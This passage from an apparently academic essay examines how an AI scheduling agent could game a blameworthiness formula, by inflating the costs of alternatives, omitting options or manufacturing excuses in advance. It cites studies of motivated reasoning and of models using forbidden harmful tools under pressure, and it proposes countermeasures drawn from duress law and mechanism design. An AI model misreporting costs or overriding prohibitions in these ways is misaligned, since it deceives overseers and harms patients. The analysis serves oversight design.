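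If the AI leaves waiting off its list of options, the degree of blameworthiness falls to 0.285, the same effect as greatly overstating the cost of waiting. If it also leaves out asking, the degree falls to 0. No reported cost can lower the degree to 0 as long as N must be larger than every cost.

Finally, the agent can understate how much an alternative would help. If it claims that waiting leaves a 0.5 chance of an interruption instead of 0.2, the probability difference falls to 0.3 and waiting contributes only 0.21. Asking now contributes more than waiting, so the degree is again 0.285. The agent can also understate the risk of running the job, which shrinks the probability difference for every alternative. If it reports a 0.5 chance of an interruption for that action instead of 0.8, asking no longer seems to help, and the degree falls to 0.21.

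False probabilities are usually easier to challenge than false costs. The hospital can check how often jobs have interrupted the booking system at night, but a log of delays does not show how bad a six-hour delay is for the agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also let us correct unreasonable probabilities, as with the careless doctor, but they do not discuss correcting unreasonable utilities in the same way. Friedenberg and Halpern do allow the cost function to be society's rather than the agent's.

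If an agent receives credit as well as blame, it can benefit from overstating a cost even when it behaves well. Under the repaired formula for praise, with M = 100, waiting until night has a degree of praiseworthiness of 0.72. If the agent reports that waiting costs 90, the degree rises to 0.96.

### Excuses based on true figures

An agent may also have a strong excuse without reporting anything false. Many artificial agents receive a reward for completing a task and lose it if they choose a safer action that leaves the task unfinished. If this loss counts as a cost, then the more a designer rewards an agent for finishing, the less the agent is to blame for harming someone else to finish.

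Suppose the scheduling agent gets an additional reward of 40 if the job runs today. Waiting then costs 30 + 40 = 70 and contributes 0.18 at N = 100. The operator would postpone the job with probability 0.3 if asked, so the expected cost of asking rises to 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 17. Asking therefore contributes 0.249, which is now the agent's degree of blameworthiness. The lost reward lowers the contributions of both alternatives, whereas a false report about waiting doesn't change the cost of asking. If the discount cannot fall below 0, a reward of 317 or more reduces the agent's blameworthiness to 0.

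The agent would be reporting its losses accurately. The mistake is to treat those losses as an excuse, and the designer may have made that mistake rather than the agent. Louis's lost inheritance raised the same problem, but his gain came from his cousin's death. The scheduling agent's reward comes from running the job, so a rule that excluded only gains from the harm itself would not exclude that reward.

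An agent can also raise the true cost of an alternative in advance. In the morning, the scheduling agent could fill the night with other jobs, so that postponing this one really would cost 90. An accurate calculation for the afternoon's choice would then give a degree of blameworthiness of 0.285, the same as the false report did, and checking the agent's figures against the queue would confirm them. Only a comparison that starts in the morning includes the option of keeping the night free and postponing the job. With that option included, the degree returns to 0.42, assuming the option would have cost 30 and filling the night cost nothing.

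But we cannot assume that an agent raised a cost to gain an excuse. It may have filled the night because the work was urgent. To tell the difference, we would need to know whether it expected to face this afternoon's choice and whether it could have scheduled the other jobs for another time at little or no cost.

An agent may also sincerely value something too much. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rescue case, the agent values its new shoes at 10.5 and each life at 10. Saving Tom and Jim, which would ruin the shoes, is worth 8.5 to it overall, while saving George is worth 9, so it saves George. Tom was certain to die unless the agent chose the other rescue, which costs 10.5 more if we count the shoes but not George's death. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for Tom's death is therefore

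- 1 × (12 − 10.5)/12 = 0.125 at N = 12;
- 1 × (100 − 10.5)/100 = 0.895 at N = 100.

At N = 12, the agent is nearly blameless because it values its shoes more than Tom's life. If it valued them at 0.5, its degree of blameworthiness would be 0.958. A perfect lie detector would detect no lie, because the agent reports its values accurately and acts on them. Choosing a larger N restores most of the blame, but it would do the same for an agent with a much better reason for not saving Tom.

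Making N depend on the harm does not solve this problem if the same agent also supplies the value of the harm. If the agent values Tom's death at 10 and Scheffler's multiplier is 1, a cost of 10.5 excuses the agent completely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention does identify the motive. If the comparison includes saving Tom and Jim, the definition implies that the agent intended to keep its shoes from being ruined as well as to save George. But the blame formula does not include intention.

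An artificial agent could acquire such values from training. If its designers penalized delays heavily, it might treat a few hours' delay as worse than a serious interruption at a hospital. It would then be less likely to wait and less blameworthy for not waiting.

### Costs reported within a group

When agents share blame, an agent that overstates its own costs can shift blame to the others. In the committee that failed to pass a bill, the second member could lower her share from 0.120 to 0.073 by claiming that changing her vote would have cost 2,000 instead of 500. The group's degree of blame would not change, so her six colleagues would bear the other 0.047 between them, which gives them a reason to challenge her claim.

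If an agent exaggerates the cost of coordinating, the other members' blame can fall along with its own, so they have no reason to dispute the claim. When the scheduling agent and the operator could have moved the bookings together at an extra cost of 20, their group degree of blameworthiness was 0.64, of which the agent bore 0.395 and the operator 0.245. If the agent reports that the move would have cost 60, the joint option contributes only 0.32, which is less than the agent's own 0.42. Friedenberg and Halpern require a group to be at least as blameworthy as any group within it, so the total becomes 0.42. The agent's share falls to 0.285 and the operator's to 0.135.

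Both agents benefit from the false report, and if they never tried to move the bookings, there is no record to show it is false. Asking each agent to check the other's figures would therefore help catch false reports of private costs, but not necessarily of joint costs.

### How trained models justify breaking rules

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI systems inflate the costs of alternatives to lower their score on a blame measure. But there is evidence about related behaviour, including how models reason when they have learned to prefer one option and are told to choose another.

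In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in five settings. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In one setting, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for preferring risky options, safe options, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs. They then gave the trained models written principles that required the opposite behaviour. For example, a model trained to prefer immediate payoffs had to follow principles that favoured waiting.

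As training progressed, the models followed the principles less often and produced more reasoning that twisted them or played down possible harms. In one case, a model produced the argument that writing a racist essay would benefit society because the anger it caused would lead to action against racism. Another language model rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated by the desired conclusion). One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples from one setting, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of the model's.

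If the scheduling agent had learned to run jobs at once, we might therefore expect its stated reasons to favour doing so. It might describe a small delay as serious or an interruption as unlikely. However, Howe and Carroll did not ask for numerical costs or reward low blame scores. In four of the settings, their main prompts asked models to say which answer they thought was correct before working through the principles, which may have encouraged the models to defend that answer. When Howe and Carroll told the models to follow the principles directly, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily. The results come from one small model and about 60 test examples per setting, so they do not show how common motivated reasoning is in larger systems.

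### Choices when the safe option keeps failing

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) also shows that models often abandon a safe option when it prevents them from finishing a task. In each of its 5,874 test scenarios, a model can use either a safe tool or a harmful one. The model is told that both tools would complete the task, that the harmful one is forbidden, and what damage it would do. The model then receives increasingly insistent messages that put it under one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, a lack of resources or a financial loss.

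All the models that the researchers analysed in most detail chose the harmful tool much more often under high pressure than under none. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score for choosing it under pressure, at 79.0 per cent. This suggests that the prospect of failing a task can outweigh an explicit prohibition, so counting lost task reward as an excuse is risky.

However, the experiment did not vary the cost of a working safe option, because the safe tool always returned an error. The model was told that it had not caused the error. The model could finish the task only by using the harmful tool, so its alternatives were to keep trying or to give up. To test how cost affects a model's choice, we would need a safe tool that always works but takes, say, one minute in some scenarios and an hour in others.

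The name of the harmful tool also mattered. When Sehwag and colleagues gave it a harmless-sounding name but kept its function and warnings the same, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 59.3 per cent instead of 15.8 per cent. This is a problem for anyone inferring costs from a model's choices, as Hammond and Belle's system does with people, because the safe option would seem much more costly to o4-mini when the harmful tool had the harmless-sounding name.

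### Errors in estimating effort

An agent that calculates its own blame may have to estimate how long each alternative would take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) compared four models' predictions of how long they would need for 68 tasks with the actual times. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.11 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.60 times. Two smaller open models tended to underestimate, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time. On six multi-step tasks that required tools, estimates were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10.

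GPT-5 also had difficulty comparing two tasks. In 11 pairs where the task that seemed harder took less time, it identified the longer task only twice. The blame formula depends on the difference between two costs, so this kind of error could make an alternative with the lower cost appear to have the higher one. However, the sample is small, and Garikaparthi chose the pairs to mislead the models.

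Newer agents make smaller errors, but most of their estimates are still too high. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, compared agents' forecasts for 222 tasks with how long they took in separate runs without a time limit:

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error, in either direction | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8 times | about 3 times |
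| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |

Errors of this size would noticeably change the blame scores. Suppose the scheduling agent's costs consisted entirely of its own working time and it overestimated them by a factor of 3. It would put the cost of waiting at 90 and of asking at 15, and its degree of blameworthiness at N = 100 would fall from 0.42 to 0.255. With a factor of 1.4, it would fall to 0.348.

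These overestimates are not evidence that the agents exaggerated strategically. The agents had no apparent reason to do so, because their forecasts did not affect a score or what they were allowed to do. The smaller models in Garikaparthi's study underestimated instead, which would have increased their measured blame.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested whether agents could work for a requested length of time, which bears on whether an agent could actually raise a cost. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of its runs. In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish the task and then explicitly went to sleep. They point out that sleeping is not evidence of trying to evade a monitor, and the agent had been asked to work for the full period. But the result shows that an agent sometimes takes longer than it needs. If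 designers estimated the cost of an alternative from earlier runs, an agent that prolonged those runs could inflate the estimate without reporting a false figure.

### Distinguishing error from strategy

To test whether an agent inflates costs strategically, we could ask it to estimate the costs of the same actions under two conditions. In one, the estimates would determine its blame score, and in the other they would have no consequences. If the agent judges time badly, its estimates should be about the same in both. If it is inflating costs, its estimates for the alternatives it rejects should rise when they affect the score, while its estimate for the action it prefers should stay the same or fall. At N = 100, a capable strategist would also exaggerate the cost of waiting before that of asking, because waiting is the decisive alternative.

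Even a clear difference between the conditions would not prove that the agent planned to deceive anyone. Suppose designers train an agent to achieve low blame scores. Its cost estimates vary between attempts, and attempts with higher estimates for the safer alternatives earn better scores. Training would then strengthen whatever produced those estimates, so a random error could become a consistent bias in the agent's favour. The agent might still be reporting the costs as it had learned to estimate them.

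## Rules that limit excuses based on cost

### Costs set by someone else

An agent cannot exaggerate its costs if someone else sets them. Friedenberg and Halpern allow the cost function to be society's, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave N and part of the choice of action-cost variables to the modeller. A hospital could therefore publish standard costs, such as 5 for asking the operator and 5 for each hour of delay. Waiting six hours until night would then cost 30. If the hospital also fixes N at 100, the scheduling agent's degree of blameworthiness for running the job at once stays at 0.42, whatever the agent reports about its costs.

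Standard costs also stop an agent from using its odd values as an excuse. The agent that valued its shoes more than Tom's life would get only the discount that other people think ruined shoes deserve. But standard costs do not help if the agent leaves waiting off its list of options, understates the risk of running the job, or fills the night with other work so that the job has to wait 18 hours and the standard cost really is 90.

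Criminal courts face a similar problem with duress, a defence for people who commit a crime because someone threatens them. Only the defendant knows how frightened he was, and he has good reason to exaggerate. *Duress*, a section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, therefore allows the defence only if "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation" would have been unable to resist the threat. The wording comes from the Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws. In the English case *Regina v Graham (Paul)* (1981), Lord Lane defended a similar test, arguing that public policy required an objective limit on duress.

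The trial that led to *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), a decision of the House of Lords, shows how such a test works. Hasan admitted forcing his way into a house with a knife and trying to steal the contents of a safe. He said that a violent drug dealer had threatened to harm him and his family if he refused. The judge gave the jury four questions, each of which has a rough counterpart in the blameworthiness formula:

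| Question for the jury | Counterpart in the formula |
|---|---|
| Did he genuinely believe that his family would suffer serious harm if he refused? | The cost as the agent saw it |
| Would a reasonable person of his age and background have done the same? | A standard set by others |
| Could he have avoided the burglary without harm to his family? | An alternative with a low cost |
| Had he voluntarily put himself where he knew threats were likely? | An earlier choice that raised the cost |

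Hasan's defence failed if the jurors were sure that the answer to any of these points went against him, and they convicted him. The judge allowed for his age and background but otherwise told the jury to judge everybody by the same standards. A hospital could similarly adjust its standard costs for facts that others can check, such as how busy the servers are, but not for the agent's own preferences.

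### A closed list of costs

The hospital also has to decide which losses count. An extra reward of 40 for finishing the job today lowered the scheduling agent's degree of blameworthiness from 0.42 to 0.249, because the agent would have lost the reward by waiting. If the list of action-cost variables contains only effort and delay, the degree returns to 0.42, however large the reward. The Hawaii duress statute similarly covers only unlawful force against a person, so a defendant cannot claim duress on the ground that he would otherwise have lost money.

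However, a lost reward can still enter the calculation as a different kind of cost. If a delay is bad only because the agent earns less, then assigning the delay a cost of 30 counts the lost reward. Excluding that reward reduces the cost of waiting to zero and raises the degree of blameworthiness to 0.6. The hospital should therefore base the cost it assigns to delay on how the delay affects the people who need the results.

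Leaving out the reward can also hide a real loss. Designers often use rewards to represent something that matters, and the reward of 40 may have been their estimate of what patients lose when results arrive a day late. If so, they should list that loss and explain how they arrived at the figure.

### An option with a fixed cost and effect

A designer could fix the figures for one option that is usually available, such as asking an operator or pausing, instead of setting every cost. Suppose the hospital decides that asking costs 5 and reduces the chance of an interruption by 0.3 compared with running the job at once. At N = 100, asking always contributes 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. Because the degree of blameworthiness is the largest contribution from any alternative, it cannot fall below 0.285, even if the agent claims that waiting is impossible.

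This minimum disappears if the agent may restate how much asking helps:

| What the agent reports about waiting | Blame if the figures for asking are fixed | Blame if the agent also claims that asking would not help |
|---|---|---|
| It costs 30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| It costs 60 | 0.285 | 0.24 |
| It costs 90 | 0.285 | 0.06 |
| It is impossible | 0.285 | 0 |

A smaller lie also works. If the agent claims that asking leaves a 0.7 chance of an interruption instead of 0.5, asking contributes only 0.095. The hospital also has to set the risk estimate for running the job, because the agent could also make asking look useless by understating that risk.

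The minimum's effect on the agent's choice depends on how the hospital uses the score. If the agent must choose the least costly action with a degree of at most 0.3, a minimum of 0.285 does not stop it from running the job. With a limit of 0.25, an honest agent asks, and so does one that falsely reports a cost of 90 for waiting. With a limit of 0.2, an honest agent has to wait, because asking has a degree of 0.225 compared with waiting. The false report lowers this degree to 0.045, so the dishonest agent can still ask. The fixed option can therefore stop an agent from doing worse than asking, but the agent can still avoid a better action, such as waiting, by lying about its cost.

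The fixed figures will sometimes be wrong. If the operator is asleep and cannot be reached, the agent still gets a degree of 0.285 for not asking him. The hospital could handle this as Hawaii law handles prison escapes. Under *Choice of evils*, another section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, a prisoner who escapes from a serious threat has a defence only if complaining to the authorities was impossible or had repeatedly failed, and there was no time to go to court. He must also have used no violence against staff or other innocent people, and must report promptly once he is safe. The hospital could remove asking from the calculation only if the agent's log includes an attempted call to the operator, and require the agent to report afterwards what it did.

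The agent may also influence how well asking works. If it describes every job as safe, the operator may approve them all, and asking will no longer prevent any interruptions. A hospital that updated its figures from these cases would conclude that asking does not help, and the minimum would fall to 0. The hospital should instead estimate the effect from cases in which the operator could check the risk himself.

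### Comparing predicted and actual costs

If the agent supplies its own figures, the hospital can compare them with what happens. Suppose the agent predicts an 18-hour delay whenever it considers waiting, but the jobs it postpones start after six hours. If each hour of delay costs 5, the hospital can correct the predicted cost from 90 to 30, which raises the degree of blameworthiness for running the job from 0.285 to 0.42. This correction works whether the agent was mistaken or lying, but the hospital still has to set the cost per hour of delay.

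If the agent never takes an option, there is no actual cost to compare with its estimate. An agent that exaggerates the cost of waiting may therefore avoid having to wait, and so never produce the evidence that would reveal the exaggeration. Records from other occasions can also mislead. Suppose waiting costs 10 on half of all nights and 50 on the other half, and the agent waits only when the cost is 10. The average cost in the log is then 10, so the hospital would calculate a degree of blameworthiness of 0.54 for running the job on a night when waiting costs 50, when the correct figure is 0.30. An agent that wanted excuses could instead wait only on the nights when waiting costs 50.

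Random trials avoid this selection. When the agent rejects waiting, the hospital could make it wait anyway with probability 1/20. This adds at most 30/20 = 1.5 to the average cost of a decision, and the trials are safe because waiting is the option least likely to interrupt the bookings. The hospital never needs to force the agent to run a job at once, because the agent has no reason to exaggerate the cost of the action it prefers.

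The hospital also needs a penalty to deter lying. The agent minimized the sum of its true cost and 150 times its degree of blameworthiness. Falsely reporting a cost of 90 for waiting lowered this sum from 30 to 11.75, a gain of 18.25. If one case in twenty is a trial that exposes the lie, the penalty must be at least 19 × 18.25, or about 347, to cancel the gain from the other nineteen.

Such a large penalty would also punish honest errors. Even the most accurate agent in the *AgentTime* experiments was typically wrong about durations by a factor of 2.6. The hospital would do better to look for a pattern over many cases, such as an agent that overestimates the cost of the options it rejects but not of the ones it chooses. Trials can also fail if the agent recognizes them and works slowly to inflate the measured cost of waiting.

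### Charging for harm instead of blame

Economists have designed mechanisms that make honest reports the best choice even when nobody can check them. The best known is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Participants report what each option is worth to them, and the mechanism selects the option with the highest total reported value. Each participant then pays an amount equal to the loss that their participation causes the others.

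In the scheduling example, the agent would report its costs, and the hospital would choose the action with the lowest sum of reported cost and expected harm. It would then charge the agent for that expected harm. If an interruption is as bad as a loss of 200, the sums are:

| Action | Expected harm | Sum with true costs | Sum if the agent reports 90 for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run now | 160 | 160 | 160 |
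| Ask operator first | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Wait until night | 40 | 70 | 130 |

If the agent is honest, the hospital chooses waiting, and the agent bears a cost of 30 plus a charge of 40. If it lies, the hospital chooses asking, and the agent bears a cost of 5 plus a charge of 100, which leaves it 35 worse off. In general, the agent's true cost plus its charge equals the true sum for whichever action the hospital chooses. The agent therefore does best when the hospital chooses the action with the lowest true sum, and an honest report ensures that. If waiting really cost 90, the agent could say so and the hospital would rightly choose asking. If the hospital insisted on a standard cost of 30, it would still choose waiting.

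The charge has this effect because reported costs change it only by changing which action is chosen. A penalty based on blameworthiness falls as the reported cost of the alternatives rises, even if the action stays the same. If the hospital added a truthful mechanism but kept that penalty, the agent would still have a reason to lie. The hospital would have to replace the penalty with a charge for harm and calculate blame only for information. Doing so would also give the agent's costs the same weight as the harm to others, as the Hand formula does.

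Two other conditions are hard to meet. First, the agent has to weigh the charge in the same units as its other costs. A company does this if it pays the charge in money, but a trained model has no money, so its designers would have to subtract the charge from its reward and hope that training made it respond as intended. Second, someone other than the agent must estimate the risks. If the agent could report a 0.2 chance that running the job would cause an interruption, its expected charge would be only 40 and it would run the job. The hospital could instead charge 200 after each actual interruption, but then the payment would depend on luck.

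With several participants, a group can still gain by agreeing to misreport together. Honest reporting also does not improve an agent's values. An agent that cares more about its shoes than about a stranger's life could report this truthfully, and the mechanism would take that preference into account. However, the agent would gain nothing by filling the night with other jobs to create an excuse. If waiting then really cost 90, the best available sum would rise from 70 to 105, and the agent would bear the difference.

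### Excuses that agents create for themselves

When the hospital scores blame instead of charging for harm, filling the night is still a good way to gain an excuse. The hospital could withdraw the excuse while still counting waiting as a cost of 30. English courts do something similar with duress. According to the LCCSA's *R v HASAN (2005)*, a case summary from an association of London criminal solicitors, the House of Lords excluded the defence for people who voluntarily associate with criminals when they foresaw, or should have foreseen, a risk of violent threats. In *R v Ali* (2008), as the New Law Journal reported it, Lord Justice Dyson added that the foreseeable risk of compulsion matters, not the kind of crime the others are involved in.

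Hawaii has a milder rule for necessity, the defence that justifies breaking the law to avoid a greater harm. A defendant who recklessly or negligently created the emergency, or carelessly judged the act to be necessary, loses the defence only for offences that require no more than recklessness or negligence. The official commentary suggests that negligence may now rule out the defence more widely. A similar rule for the scheduling agent would cover both a night that the agent had filled itself and a careless overestimate of the cost of waiting.

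In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (1985), the legal scholar Paul Robinson found such rules inconsistent and often irrational. He points out that the Model Penal Code's necessity rule, which Hawaii copied, mentions only recklessness and negligence. Someone who deliberately creates the emergency therefore seems to keep the defence that a careless person loses.

Robinson also argues against withdrawing the defence altogether. He imagines a driver whose faulty muffler starts a forest fire, and who then burns a field as a firebreak to save a town. If the driver had no defence for burning the field, he might let the town burn, even though a stranger would be justified in burning the same field. Robinson would keep the defence for the later act and judge the earlier one separately, according to what the person intended or foresaw at the time. Someone who starts a forest fire so that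 he can burn his enemy's farm as a firebreak would be liable for intentionally destroying the farm. If he was only aware that this might happen, he would be liable for recklessly destroying it.

A contrived defence is one whose conditions the defendant deliberately created. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that the law usually bars such a defence, while most theorists would allow it but punish the defendant for contriving it. Alexander (2012), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, thinks there is no theoretical problem. If we assess a person's culpability each time he acts, he can be culpable when he creates the conditions and not when he later acts under them.

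We can do the same with the blameworthiness formula. The scheduling agent's degree for the afternoon stays at 0.285. For the morning, we compare filling the night with keeping it free. Suppose the agent would run the job at once if the night were full and wait if it were free. At N = 100, its degree for the morning's decision depends on what it knew then:

| The agent's situation in the morning | Probability difference | Extra cost of keeping the night free | Degree of blameworthiness |
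|---|---|---|---|
| It was certain that the risky job would arrive, and could have put the other jobs elsewhere at no cost | 0.6 | 30 | 0.42 |
| It was certain that the risky job would arrive, but moving the other jobs would have cost 40 | 0.6 | 70 | 0.18 |
| It saw a 0.1 chance that the risky job would arrive, and could have put the other jobs elsewhere at no cost | 0.06 | 3 | 0.06 |

An agent that had urgent work, or could not have expected the risky job, therefore gets much less blame than one that created an excuse for no good reason. We should not add the morning's degree to the afternoon's, because the total in the first case would be 0.705, although the agent could have reduced the risk by only 0.6.

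Robinson's method also helps with options that an agent overlooks. In one of his examples, a police officer with poor eyesight decides not to wear his glasses and kills an arrestee who he wrongly thinks is threatening him with a gun. Robinson judges the decision not to wear the glasses. Similarly, if the scheduling agent never considered waiting because it did not check the night's schedule, we can judge its decision not to check.

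Robinson acknowledges that his approach is complex and that proof is difficult. To use the table, the hospital must know what the agent expected in the morning, and the agent may be the only source. The formula also cannot distinguish an agent that filled the night to gain an excuse from one that foresaw the effect and did not care. Robinson would treat the first as intentional and the second as reckless, so we would need a separate test of intention.

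### Costs set too low

All these rules are based on the assumption that agents exaggerate costs, but sometimes a high cost is real. Suppose the scheduling agent knows that the job's owner must pay a penalty of 60 if the results are late, so waiting costs 90. The hospital does not know this and uses its standard cost of 30. If the agent's degree of blameworthiness may not exceed 0.2, it has to wait. Waiting costs 85 more than asking but reduces the hospital's expected loss by only 0.3 × 200 = 60, so the rule forces the agent to make a sacrifice larger than the benefit to others.

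A closed list of costs can lead to the same error on a larger scale. If the list contained only effort and delay, Bob's death would not count as a cost of saving Tom, and Bob would be fully blameworthy for refusing to die. According to the official commentary on the Model Penal Code, quoted in a legal text on vLex, the law is hypocritical if it demands something judges would not claim they could do themselves. The commentary on Hawaii's duress statute contains a similar objection to condemning people for what most others would have done. In Hasan's trial, the judge told the jurors that they were "not expected to imagine a saint".

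An objective standard can still be demanding. According to guidance from Australia's Attorney-General's Department, a defendant's response to a threat must be reasonable, which implies that people must sometimes endure the threatened harm. If we apply that idea to standard costs, the hospital should base them on what it could reasonably expect an agent to accept given the danger to patients, rather than simply choosing low figures to prevent abuse.

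The hospital could also let the agent prove that a particular case is different. In Hawaii, a defendant who claims duress has to show that the facts more likely than not support him. The scheduling agent could produce the contract with the late penalty, and the hospital would raise the cost of waiting to 90. Without evidence, the standard cost of 30 would apply. If the hospital instead counted only what the agent could prove, an agent with no documents would have a cost of 0 for waiting and a degree of blameworthiness of 0.6 for running the job, even though everyone knows that delays cost something.

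Some costs, such as mental effort or emotional strain, may be impossible to document, so that a person's own word is the only evidence of them. If we accept such claims, others can make them falsely, but if we reject them, we will sometimes blame people for refusing a sacrifice that was much greater than we thought.
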